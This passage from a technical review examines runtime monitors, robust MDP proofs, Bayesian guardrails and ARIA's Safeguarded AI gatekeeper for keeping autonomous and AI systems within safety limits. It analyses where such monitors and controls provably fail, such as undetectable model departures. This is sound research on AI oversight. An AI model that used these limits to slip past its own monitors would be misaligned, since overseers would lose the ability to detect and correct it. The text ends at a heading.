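Suppose an action is safe in situation x but unsafe in situation x′. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- ᾱ is the largest acceptable probability that the gate allows an unsafe action in x′.
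- β is the largest acceptable probability that the gate refuses the safe action in x, which measures the loss of usefulness.
- δ is the total variation distance between the observations in x and those in x′.

The theorem states that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts with x, where the gate allows the action with probability at least 1 − β. The probability of any event based on the observations differs by at most δ between x and x′, so the gate allows the action in x′ with probability at least 1 − β − δ. But the action is unsafe in x′, so the gate allows it there with probability at most ᾱ. Therefore 1 − β − δ ≤ ᾱ, which rearranges to the theorem.

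The table shows how often the gate must refuse the safe action.

| Permitted risk of allowing the unsafe action (ᾱ) | Least refusal rate if δ = 0 | Least refusal rate if δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 69% |
| 10% | 90% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |

With δ = 0, no gate can do better than a biased coin toss that ignores the observations. With δ = 0.3, a gate can do at most 30 percentage points better than the coin toss. Keeping both kinds of error at 1 per cent requires a δ of at least 0.98. If a refusal counts as an alarm, this is the same limit that applied to the monitor of the sticking wheel.

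In another of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm held an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The arm had to avoid spilling any rice, so pouring was safe only if the bottle was empty. A safety controller predicted the risk of a spill and could stop the arm. The researchers had set its threshold using 50 recorded spills, aiming to let through about 12 per cent of the pours that would cause a spill.

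They tested 50 full and 50 empty bottles with each set of sensors. With only a camera, the arm poured from 14 per cent of the full bottles and 18 per cent of the empty ones. If we treat each trial as one decision, ᾱ was 0.14 and β was 0.82, so δ was at least 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 50 trials of each kind. With a touch sensor added to the finger, the arm still poured from 14 per cent of the full bottles, but from 60 per cent of the empty ones, so β was 0.40 and δ was at least 0.46.

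### What the remedies cost

The touch sensor in this experiment more than tripled the number of safe pours without causing more spills. Adding a suitable sensor is the most direct way to deal with a hidden state, and the sensor can also record harm that would otherwise go unnoticed. But someone has to know what to measure. Kim and colleagues chose tasks where the missing quantity was obvious, and acknowledge that it would be harder to identify in a more complex environment.

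They also tried using the thermal camera only during training, when the world model learned to predict thermal images from colour images. The robot then ran on the colour camera alone. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, so missing information did not fully explain the original colour-camera controller's failures. But it lifted the pan earlier on average, and at less consistent temperatures, than the controller that used the thermal camera while running. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it couldn't detect when the wax was getting too hot.

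Deliberate probing can supply evidence about untried actions. *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (2026) recommends choosing an observation or intervention for which the competing models predict clearly different results. In Yu's example, a familiar action yields a reward of 1/2 in both of two possible worlds, while an untried action yields 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. If a learner chooses the untried action with probability p, without having tested it, its expected loss relative to the best action is (1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second. The larger of these is always at least 1/4. A single trial of the untried action shows which world is real and reduces the later loss to zero.

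But if the payoff of 0 stands for a crash, the trial may cause that crash. A probe has to be safe in every world that is still possible. For example, the engineers could pull hard on the pin while the robot stands on level ground, although this would wear the pin further. The yearly tests of valves and transmitters in industrial safety systems are probes of this kind.

Many probes are also needed when each one gives only weak evidence. For sensors with linear readings and normally distributed noise, Wan and colleagues show that T observations can raise δ to at most s√T/2, where s is the largest difference, in standard deviations of the noise, that any probe can make between the average readings in the two situations. Reaching δ = 0.98 takes at least 385 observations if s is 0.1, and more than 38,000 if s is 0.01. If s is zero, as in the boat when no pump command makes the total depend on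 the imbalance, no number of probes will help. Zhu and colleagues also find that the work needed to verify a proposed behaviour grows with the inverse square of the advantage at stake.

A system can look for evidence without taking risky actions. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) describes how to plan observations that reduce the monitor's uncertainty about future safety. Hu and colleagues describe active diagnosis, in which a supervisor blocks some of the system's actions so that the remaining behaviour reveals faults. Blocking actions makes the system less capable, and finding a suitable supervisor can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

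Another option is to state the safety specification only in terms of quantities that the sensors can measure. Kim and colleagues did this for the wax, which counted as overheated when its average brightness in the thermal image passed a threshold. A monitor with a thermal camera can check this directly, but a small hot spot could scorch the wax without raising the average much. For the pin, the specification could require fewer than 5,000 parkings between replacements. The robot can count its parkings perfectly, satisfy this specification and still roll into the stairwell. Such a specification protects people only if the measured quantity limits the harm, and the monitor can't test whether it does.

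The remaining option is to act safely without finding out which world is real. Wan and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule this out. A gate can allow only actions that are safe in every situation consistent with the observations. In the rice experiment, being this cautious with only the camera meant refusing 82 per cent of the harmless pours. The fallback must also be safe in all of those situations, so parking on the pin is not acceptable. Alternatively, engineers may be able to prove at the design stage that the dangerous situation can't arise.

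Replacing the pin early would be cheaper. If it might wear by up to three units per parking, the engineers can replace it after 3,333 parkings instead of 5,000, which takes about 50 per cent more pins. If it might wear by up to ten units, they have to replace it after 999 parkings, which takes five times as many pins as replacing it after 5,000. Neither schedule requires a wear sensor, but both require an upper limit on the wear rate, which the engineers can't get from the robot's readings. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* notes that better calibration can't recover a hazard that the model's hypotheses leave out. The engineers would have to get the limit another way, for instance by testing pins from each delivery until they break.

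## Proving safety for a set of models instead of testing one

A proof can allow for uncertain probabilities by covering every model in a credal set. If the real environment is in the set, the bound on harm holds without relying on a monitor to raise an alarm, even if the models differ in ways that no sensor can detect.

### Worst-case value iteration

The corridor is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A robust MDP allows a set of distributions for each state and action instead of one. In the most common kind, the interval MDP, each probability has a lower and an upper limit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a robust MDP as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an opponent called nature chooses the worst probabilities in the set.

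For example, a corridor might have only two cells between the stairwell and the door, with cell 1 next to the stairwell. Each step towards the door slips with a probability between 0.15 and 0.35. In cell 1, the robot can also grab an old handrail. This ends the crossing safely with probability 0.6, but otherwise the rail breaks and the robot falls.

Let V₁ and V₂ be the lowest risks of a fall that the robot can guarantee from the two cells. Robust value iteration starts with both at zero and repeats two updates, using the values from the previous round:

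- V₁ = the smaller of 0.4 (handrail) and 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × V₂ (step)
- V₂ = 0.35 × V₁ + 0.65 × 0

Both updates use a slip probability of 0.35 because a slip is always the worse outcome, so nature makes it as likely as possible.

| Round | Cell 1: risk of stepping | Cell 1: risk of the handrail | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
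| 4 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

After round 4 the values stop changing, and the robot in cell 1 should grab the handrail. If the slip probability were known to be 0.25, the risk of stepping would be only 31 per cent, so the robot would step. The robust policy is riskier in the expected conditions, but its guarantee covers the whole set.

Nature's choice takes a little more work to calculate when a move has more than two outcomes. Suppose the robot can slip (0.15 to 0.35), stay in place (0 to 0.2) or move as intended (0.5 to 0.85). Suilen and colleagues describe a procedure that first gives each outcome its lower limit, which uses 0.65 of the probability. The remaining 0.35 goes to the worst outcomes first, so slipping gets another 0.2 and staying in place gets 0.15.

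### The price of independent choices

Value iteration works here because nature can choose the probabilities in each cell separately. A set with this property is called rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that finding the worst case for a fixed policy is then another MDP, in which nature chooses the actions. Without rectangularity, even this calculation can be NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in all cases. The proof takes a problem known to be NP-hard, deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, and encodes it as a question about the worst case.

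Ou and Bi (2024) note in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that rectangular sets are also known to be conservative. For example, suppose a robot has to make one critical step left and later one critical step right, and a slip on either means a fall. Each step has a slip probability of 0.25, and a steady wind adds up to 0.1 to it in one direction and subtracts the same amount in the other. The risk of a fall is then at most 45 per cent, because a wind that makes one step harder makes the other easier. A rectangular set lets the wind oppose both steps, which raises the bound to 58 per cent.

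### Learning the set from data

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard way to learn an interval MDP. Engineers count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability. To limit the chance that one or more intervals miss the true value to δ, they divide δ equally among the intervals. By the union bound, the resulting set of MDPs contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, so any bound proved for the whole set holds for the true MDP with at least that confidence. If an action has never been tried in a state, each of its transition probabilities there gets the interval from 0 to 1.

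Suppose the robot makes 100 trial moves in each of the original corridor's nine cells and slips on 25 of the 100 in each cell. With δ at 5 per cent, a separate interval for each cell allows slip probabilities up to about 0.39, and the proved bound on the probability of a fall is about 10 per cent. If the engineers know that the slip probability is the same in every cell, they can pool all 900 moves, which lowers the upper limit to 0.28 and the bound to 0.9 per cent.

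The 5 per cent chance (δ) that the set misses the truth also counts towards the total risk, because the proof gives no protection in that case. Lowering δ to 0.1 per cent raises the proved bound to 1.4 per cent but reduces the total from 5.9 to 1.5 per cent. Unlike the risk of a slip, δ is a risk that all robots relying on these data share, so if the trial moves happened to be unrepresentative, the bound may be wrong for all of them. δ also covers only sampling error, so 900 moves on calm days give a narrow set that excludes the real wind.

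Pooling works only for probabilities that are exactly equal. Schnitzer and colleagues extend the idea to probabilities that depend on shared unknowns. In one of their examples, a Mars rover communicates over unreliable satellite channels, and its chance of getting a signal at each position is a known combination of the channels' unknown reliabilities. An interval learned at one position therefore limits the possible values of those reliabilities, which narrows the intervals at the other positions.

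They simulated 100,000 journeys and required 99.9 per cent confidence. For the smallest version of the rover problem, with pooling alone, they could show only that the probability of success was between 0 and 80 per cent. Using the shared reliabilities narrowed this to between 49 and 52 per cent, with the same data and only slightly more computing time. The final model was still a rectangular interval MDP. A tighter version, which kept more of the connections between probabilities, did not finish within two hours.

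If no combination of reliabilities fits all the intervals, the set is empty. This happens with probability at most δ when the formulas are right, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat an empty set as evidence against the formulas. Separate intervals can't provide such evidence because they always contain the observed frequencies.

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) instead uses knowledge of how a system divides into components. In a simulated aircraft problem, this cut the number of trajectories needed for the same guarantee from a million to 300,000.

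### Certificates without a known distribution

Barrier certificates can also work when the probability distribution of disturbances is unknown. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) assumes that engineers know the equations of motion and the range of possible disturbances, but not how likely each disturbance is. Its method first finds a region that the system can never leave under any disturbance in that range. It then uses independent samples of the disturbance to bound the probability of reaching this region safely.

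They also prove that if no such region exists inside the safe set, the system is certain to leave the safe set eventually, wherever it starts. A guarantee for unlimited time therefore needs a hard limit on the disturbances, and the method takes this limit as given.

For a limited time, *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) certifies a set of starting states from which the system stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep the risk over 10,000 steps to 1 per cent, ε must be about one in a million. A standard result quoted by Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, gives a sufficient number of samples,

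N = (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + m),

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the certificate and β is the chance that the samples mislead. With ten coefficients and β at 0.1 per cent, N is about 34 million.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues also consider systems whose equations are unknown. They work from samples alone, and guarantee only that most states in the safe set are likely to lead to another safe state at the next step. They recommend repeating the check as the system runs. But "most" refers to the volume of the safe set, not to where the system spends its time, and a controller might steer towards the few states that the guarantee leaves out. Guarantees over longer periods typically need prior knowledge, such as a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can differ between neighbouring states.

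### A set that shrinks during operation

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a set of world models that changes as observations arrive. They start with a list of possible models, which they call theories, give each one a prior probability, and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every observation. Before each action, a guardrail calculates the probability of harm under every theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a limit.

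The guardrail ranks theories by their current probability and keeps a theory in the plausible set if its probability is at least c times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if c is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. As long as it stays, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is at least the true probability of harm.

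The proof, like the betting monitors, uses Ville's inequality. If P is the current probability of the true theory, 1/P does not grow on average. The chance that 1/P ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. If it never does, P stays above δ times the prior, and so above c, which is enough to keep the true theory in the set.

Suppose three theories put the slip probability in the corridor at 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, with priors of 90, 8 and 2 per cent. With δ at 5 per cent, c has to be just below 0.001 to protect the least likely theory. If the first theory is true, the guardrail drops the third after about 36 moves and the second after about 190. This lowers the bound on the probability of a fall in a new crossing from 37 per cent to 4.5 per cent, and then to 0.4 per cent.

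But this list assumes the wind never changes. A theory in which the corridor is calm for 1,000 moves and then windy makes the same predictions as the calm theory until the wind starts, so earlier observations cannot distinguish the two. If the windy theory's prior is high enough, it stays in the set, and the guardrail may block move 1,001 even if that move is harmless. If the designer chooses c to exclude such theories, the guarantee no longer covers them. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of calculating the probabilities for realistic theories.

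In their experiment, an agent chose among ten actions with random rewards for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. The guardrail's performance depended heavily on c. It blocked almost every action when c was close to zero and allowed many explosions when c was close to 1. Between these extremes, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the risk over all theories.

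The risk limit for each action also matters. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 per cent, since taking a 10 per cent risk 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

### Comparing the designs

If a run lasts T = 10,000 steps, and the harm rate per step is one in a million under normal conditions and one in ten thousand under bad conditions, a proof for normal conditions bounds the probability of harm at about 1 per cent. A proof that covers both conditions gives a bound of about 63 per cent. Combining the proof for normal conditions with a monitor whose mean delay is 350 steps gives about 4.5 per cent, including 3.5 percentage points from the delay but excluding misses and fallback failures.

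The monitor seems clearly better, but only if it can detect the bad conditions. If those conditions leave the readings unchanged, as the soft pin did, the system keeps running without an alarm and the risk is 63 per cent, 14 times the 4.5 per cent figure. The bound for both conditions is still correct in that case.

A proof over a set of models can help engineers choose a better controller, though it doesn't make a given controller safer. Suppose a more cautious controller does half as much work and has a harm rate of five in a million in either condition. The table gives the approximate risk for each design, again leaving out fallback failures.

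| Design | Normal conditions | Bad conditions, detectable | Bad conditions, undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no monitor | 1% | 63% | 63% |
| Original controller with monitor | 1% | up to 4.5% | 63% |
| Cautious controller, no monitor | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The cautious controller gets half as much work done and, in normal conditions, has five times the risk. In bad conditions, it is the safer choice if the monitor would miss more than about 0.7 per cent of those conditions for the whole run.

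The two approaches can also be joined in a single proof. Suilen and colleagues describe multi-environment MDPs, in which the set is a finite list of complete models. The best policy for such a list may need memory, because past observations help identify the true model. A controller with a monitor and a fallback is a policy of this kind. Engineers could verify the controller, monitor and fallback together under each model on the list: normal throughout, bad from step 1, bad from step 2, and so on. If the monitor works as assumed, this gives a bound of about 4.5 per cent over the list, plus fallback failures.

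This calculation requires that bad conditions persist. In a rectangular set, nature can choose again at every step, so past observations give no information about its next choice. Suilen and colleagues list a result for discounted rewards: a policy without memory is optimal if the set is convex and nature chooses independently for each state and action. The same reasoning applies to the risk of harm within a fixed time if the state includes the time. No monitor can then lower the worst-case bound over the set. A proof of this kind can include a monitor's benefit only if the set is not rectangular, and finding the best policy for such a set is generally much harder.

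### A moderate set with a monitor

A hybrid design combines a safety proof for a moderately sized set of models with a monitor, such as the betting monitor of Kurečka and colleagues, that tests whether the environment has left that set.

The table shows how the proved bound for a crossing and the approximate time to an alarm change as the corridor's set gets wider. The alarm times are for the real wind, where the success probability is 0.55, with the best possible bets and α = 5 per cent.

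| Lowest success probability in the set | Proved bound on a fall | Moves until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (single model) | 0.4% | 32 |
| 0.70 | 1.4% | 60 |
| 0.65 | 4.5% | 140 |
| 0.60 | 13% | 580 |
| 0.55 | 37% | no alarm needed |

For this wind, widening the set makes both figures worse until the set includes the wind, and by then the bound is 37 per cent. Widening the set helps in milder weather. In a breeze that lowers the success probability to 0.70, a monitor of the single model would raise an alarm after about 470 moves, although the risk per crossing is at most 1.4 per cent. With a set that extends to 0.65, the chance of any alarm in this breeze is at most 5 per cent.

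A wider set can also change the policy. In the short corridor, the robot uses the handrail if the set includes slip probabilities above about 0.31. It then takes the handrail's 40 per cent risk even on days when stepping would be safer.

Engineers can put the edge of the set where the risk becomes unacceptable. If they accept a 5 per cent risk per crossing, the set can extend to a success probability of about 0.65, and an alarm then means the risk may have passed that limit. A departure just beyond the edge is hard to detect but adds little risk. At a success probability of 0.64, an alarm would take about 14,000 moves, but the bound would rise only from 4.5 to 5.6 per cent.

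*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* combines a set with switching in another way. Its set contains every noise distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded noise. The controller searches for a time to switch to the backup policy that keeps the share of failures in simulated runs below a threshold, adjusted for the size of the set. It doesn't test whether the real noise is still in the set.

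The set of models is most useful for conditions that a monitor can't detect. Suppose a hidden fault in the 10,000-step example triples the normal harm rate without changing any reading. Including the fault in the set raises the proof risk from 1 to 3 per cent. If the bad conditions are detectable and no worse than before, the monitor can still handle them, which adds 3.5 per cent. The total risk is then at most 6.5 per cent, plus the risk from misses and fallback failures, whether or not the fault is present.

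## Runtime checks in guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

When a monitor detects that the environment no longer fits any model in the set, someone has to decide what to do with the system and its proof. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI, who want quantitative safety proofs for AI systems in general, have outlined some answers.

### Inaccurate models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*

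Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a world model's assumptions may hold only part of the time. They expect conditions to drift from those in the training data, partly because powerful AI will create new situations. They therefore suggest monitoring a deployed system for signs that the model is inaccurate, and disabling the system if any appear.

Nobody can simply switch off a moving self-driving car, so they also ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their driving example, monitors check assumptions about the car's operating conditions and trigger the backup when those assumptions are about to fail. The backup has a more limited safety specification and its own world model, which assumes less. Such a backup could have saved the car on the icy road, whose fallback relied on dry-road braking. But the main controller would then always have to leave the 100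 metres that the car needs to stop on ice.

Another suggestion is to deploy a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Shorter periods make verification easier and can limit the harm from a change that the monitor misses. At a harm rate of one in ten thousand per step, running for 1,000 steps instead of 10,000 cuts the chance of harm from 63 to about 10 per cent. Verifying the same system against the same model again would give the same result, so someone has to gather new evidence between periods, for instance by inspecting the pin that holds the parked robot.

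Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of model errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 10,000 steps and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 99 per cent.

The formula treats every model error as harmful, so adding a monitor can improve the bound. Suppose the proof risk is 0.4 per cent, the chance of a model error during the run is 1 per cent, and the monitor and fallback prevent harm in nine out of ten runs with an error. Leaving aside false alarms, the bound on total risk then falls from 1.4 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But ε needs evidence too, which is as hard to collect as evidence about rare component failures.

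### The gatekeeper

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a public research funder with a £59 million programme based on similar ideas. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan as the programme's director. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the real-world consequences of another AI system's actions and keeps that system within agreed limits. The workflow has four stages:

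1. AI models and human experts write a mathematical model of the environment and a safety specification. They submit every change as a patch to a version control system, which keeps a history of the changes, and people audit each patch.
2. Developers train an autonomous system in a way that makes it easier to verify.
3. An AI model searches for a proof that, under every plausible starting condition, the probability of an unsafe run is at most some chosen percentage.
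4. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, examines the proof. The operators deploy the system only if the checker accepts it.

The AI model that searches for the proof does not have to be trustworthy, because the checker would reject a faulty proof. No such checker exists for the world model. Dalrymple calls the world model a "root of trust" and relies on human auditors to make sure it is accurate. Auditors who visited the corridor on a calm day might well have approved the world model that left out wind.

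Dalrymple's criteria for early applications would avoid some of the worst cases. The main difficulty should not be a lack of scientific understanding or detailed measurements, and the outcome should not depend too sensitively on the starting conditions. These criteria favour systems in which a monitor can measure most of what matters, unlike the boat with the hidden imbalance in its tanks.

### Two checks during operation

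The four stages end with deployment, but the thesis also includes two kinds of runtime check. One is a monitor that tests whether incoming data fit the world model, "especially the propositions claimed about it in a safety proof". Dalrymple wants it to track the functions of sensor readings and state estimates that the certificate uses, to find departures from the model that may affect safety. In the corridor, this would mean testing whether the barrier function grows on average. Dalrymple does not propose a particular test, but Giacobbe and colleagues later developed a monitor that checks for this growth.

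The other check is the black-box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues. Before each action, a verifier must certify that the backup controller would very likely be able to return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier can't certify this in time, the system switches to the backup. The verifier already certified the backup for the current situation before allowing the previous action, so by induction a certified backup is available at every step.

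As in the ModelPlex example, this means the car with dry-road brakes may hold 20 m/s only while at least 42 metres remain. The verifier relies on a good model, as the original Simplex does, so it would apply the same rule on ice. The words "very likely" also allow a small risk at each action, and these risks can add up.

In a later version of *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) asks for a backup policy that is safe in a wider variety of situations than the main policy, even if it performs less well. Dalrymple also accepts weaker guarantees, since the runtime verifier may use estimated probabilities, some of which need only become correct as computing time grows without limit. If the estimate of the proof risk is too low, harm can be more common than expected even though the world behaves exactly as modelled, so a monitor of the world model can't detect the error.

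### From gatekeepers to tools

In April 2025, ARIA (2025) planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant for the programme's machine-learning research. It cancelled the plan in November. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it.

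Nora Ammann later took over as programme director. In May 2026, she published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* that moves the £18 million to tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models and proofs. She also thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

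The plan still includes runtime monitoring, as one of six capabilities listed under human–AI interaction. Ammann says its purpose is "adding defense-in-depth", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. The monitor should check whether observations fit the model and alert people to anomalies that may affect safety. The new description no longer singles out the propositions used in the proof.

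An extra layer of protection can be useful even if nobody knows how often it fails, but a guarantee can't rely on it without a bound on its failures. Elsewhere in the thesis, Ammann gives a monitor a more demanding role. She describes physical systems made up of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, "whose composite behaviour is certified". Such a certificate would hold only for a set of models, just as the joint proof holds only for a list of environments.

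In cybersecurity, too, a safety proof relies on a world model, even though programs follow exact rules. The model might assume, for example, that memory chips keep the data stored in them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Ammann notes that seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, nonetheless withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

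### From an alarm to redeployment

Neither thesis sets out a complete procedure for responding to an alarm. The planned tools suggest four steps: diagnose the problem, patch the model, recheck the affected proofs and redeploy the system. Suppose the monitor in the windy corridor has raised an alarm and the robot has locked its wheels.

The engineers first have to find out why the alarm went off. The robot may have slipped too often because of wind, worn tyres or a faulty position sensor, or the alarm may be false. A monitor like the one by Giacobbe and colleagues reports only whether there is enough evidence of a violation, not its cause. The readings that triggered the alarm are also a biased sample, because the monitor stops when slips have been unusually common. To estimate the new slip probability, the engineers need fresh data, perhaps from trials with a barrier across the stairwell.

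If these trials show that the robot now slips on 45 per cent of its moves, the engineers can patch the model. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024) asks for models, specifications and proofs that can be updated in this way. A later call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), includes tools for updating models "in light of counterexamples or shortfalls". But more than one patch may fit the data, and engineers under pressure to restart the robot may prefer one that lets the proof pass.

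The old certificate fails with the new slip probability. The planned software should then produce a counterexample or a helpful error message. A new certificate, (9/11)^d, is valid, but it only limits the probability of a fall to at most 37 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the robot can't resume its old route, and it could work in the wind only if it started at least 23 cells from the stairwell.

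Other proofs, such as the proof that the locked wheels will hold, may also depend on assumptions about the wind. Ammann wants the software to store certificates alongside their models and to check new facts without rechecking the whole database. Adding a fact leaves earlier theorems true, but an alarm usually means that an old assumption is false, and replacing that assumption can invalidate every proof that used it. The software therefore also has to record which proofs depend on which assumptions.

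Ammann also wants every stored theorem to be guaranteed true, provided the proof checker and its axioms are sound. Such a theorem states what follows from a version of the model, so it can be true even if that version no longer describes the corridor.

The last step is to decide whether to restart. In both 2024 versions of the thesis, Dalrymple assigns go/no-go decisions about new deployments to a process involving the people affected. The engineers must also set a false-alarm probability for the new version's monitor. If they use α/2 for the first version and halve the probability for each later one, the total stays below α however often they redeploy. For the ratio test in the corridor, each halving adds only about seven moves to the detection delay.

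| Step | Planned support | Still to be worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Displays of anomalies and hidden assumptions | How to identify the cause, and how much new data to collect |
| Patch the model | Versioned models, human audits and AI assistants | How to choose between patches that fit the data |
| Recheck proofs | Incremental checking, stored certificates and counterexamples | How to find every proof that used the false assumption |
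| Redeploy | Go/no-go decisions in the 2024 plans | What evidence is enough, and how to set the new monitor |

### Missing numbers and early results

Neither the theses nor Dalrymple and colleagues' paper gives a false-alarm probability, a miss probability or a maximum detection delay for the monitor. The theses do use numbers for the proof, as in one example where the AI system's probability of injuring someone who would otherwise have been unharmed must be below one in ten thousand. A monitor that detects a change only after an hour could satisfy every description of monitoring in these documents. The closest thing to a rule for resuming operation is the suggestion that a system must pass verification at the end of each period, but the new evidence about the world that this requires is not specified.

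In its 2025 call, ARIA evaluates the human–computer interfaces, which include runtime monitoring, by user reviews of their relevance, usefulness and performance. Users can judge whether an alarm is easy to understand, but they are unlikely to notice departures from the world model that the monitor misses.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded theory projects, none of which mentions monitoring in its title. Mirco Giacobbe leads one of them, on supermartingale certificates. He also co-wrote the October 2026 paper on monitoring such certificates, which gives a bound on false alarms and, under some conditions, a bound on the detection delay. The theses lack numbers of this kind. The shared subject and researcher do not show that the paper came out of the ARIA project, and the paper's experiments were all simulations. Kurečka and colleagues, who developed the betting monitor for whole models,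 cite the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

ARIA originally planned to test the approach on physical systems. According to the programme's home page, *Safeguarded AI*, it has dropped the second round of funding for such applications, though the first-round projects will run to completion. One of these projects is on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses, and is now working with industrial partners. ARIA does not report a deployed controller or a tested monitor among the results.

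ARIA is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The projects will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

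## Whether a monitor removes the proof's condition or moves it

ARIA's current plan describes the monitor as an extra layer of protection, which is less than a guarantee about the real world. A sceptic would say that no monitor could provide such a guarantee:

1. The safety proof bounds harm only if the world model is accurate.
2. A monitor can extend the bound to inaccurate models only if its alarm comes in time and the fallback then works.
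3. Whether this happens depends on facts about the world that neither the proof nor the monitor establishes.
4. The combined guarantee is therefore still conditional, and the monitor has only moved the condition.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about software written by AI agents. A proof can show that a program meets its requirements in every situation its model allows, but not that the model fits the place where the program will run. For instance, a proof that a database survives a crash may assume that the disk saves data when told to, but the actual disk may not. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that in an open, changing world, evidence can narrow the gap between model and reality but generally can't certify that it is closed.

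### A world that defeats every monitor

The third step of the sceptic's argument has a simple proof. It applies to any monitor with a false-alarm probability of at most α, even one with perfect sensors and unlimited computing power. Suppose a corridor behaves exactly as modelled until move t, when the floor collapses under the robot.

Every series of readings before move t has the same probability as under the model, as with the soft pin that wore out unseen, so the probability of an alarm by then is at most α. In runs without an alarm, the main controller is still in charge when the floor collapses. The probability of harm is therefore at least 1 − α, and no upper bound below 1 − α can hold for every possible world.

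With α at 5 per cent, the best possible bound is 95 per cent. The other 5 per cent are robots stopped by a false alarm, and they are safe only if the floor holds a robot that stands still. Raising α would lower the bound, but at an α of 100 per cent the monitor might stop every robot at the start. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same extreme, in which a neural network is perfectly safe because its monitor never accepts an input.

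A better sensor could have measured the pin's wear, but here there is nothing to measure before move t. Real floors usually crack before they collapse, but relying on that means making an assumption about floors.

A long record of accurate predictions doesn't help either, because t can be any number. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that without assumptions about the environment, "little can be said" about how well a model fits overall. Their monitor measures only how well the model has fitted so far. After 10,000 accurate predictions, even the worst possible Brier score on the move when the floor collapses would change the average by less than 0.0002.

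Giacobbe and colleagues also aim to guarantee only the false-alarm rate, and they call their monitor's accuracy "an empirical claim" to be tested by experiment. Their bound on the detection delay doesn't apply to the collapsing floor.

### What has to be assumed instead

A useful bound needs assumptions that exclude worlds like the one with the collapsing floor. The terms of the sum η + γ + H + F suggest which assumptions would work.

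| Assumption | What can happen without it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors measure what the monitor needs, within a known error | A reflective surface hides a wall | Comparison with a different kind of sensor |
| Harm takes longer than detection and handover | The floor collapses in one step | Physical limits, and tests of how fast faults develop |
| Every departure is either large enough to detect or too small to matter | A weak wind causes falls for the whole run | A proof that also covers small departures |
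| Any calibration data match operation | Low sunlight, absent from the trials, raises no alarm | New trials where the system will operate |
| The fallback works when the model is wrong | A car brakes on ice and still crashes | Tests of the fallback in bad conditions |

Some designs replace one assumption with another. Unlike the aircraft monitor of Sinha and colleagues, the betting monitors don't need recorded faults, but they do need good observations. Giacobbe and colleagues assume that the monitor sees the system's complete state at fixed intervals, and Henzinger and colleagues also assume fully observable states.

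### Why moving the condition can help

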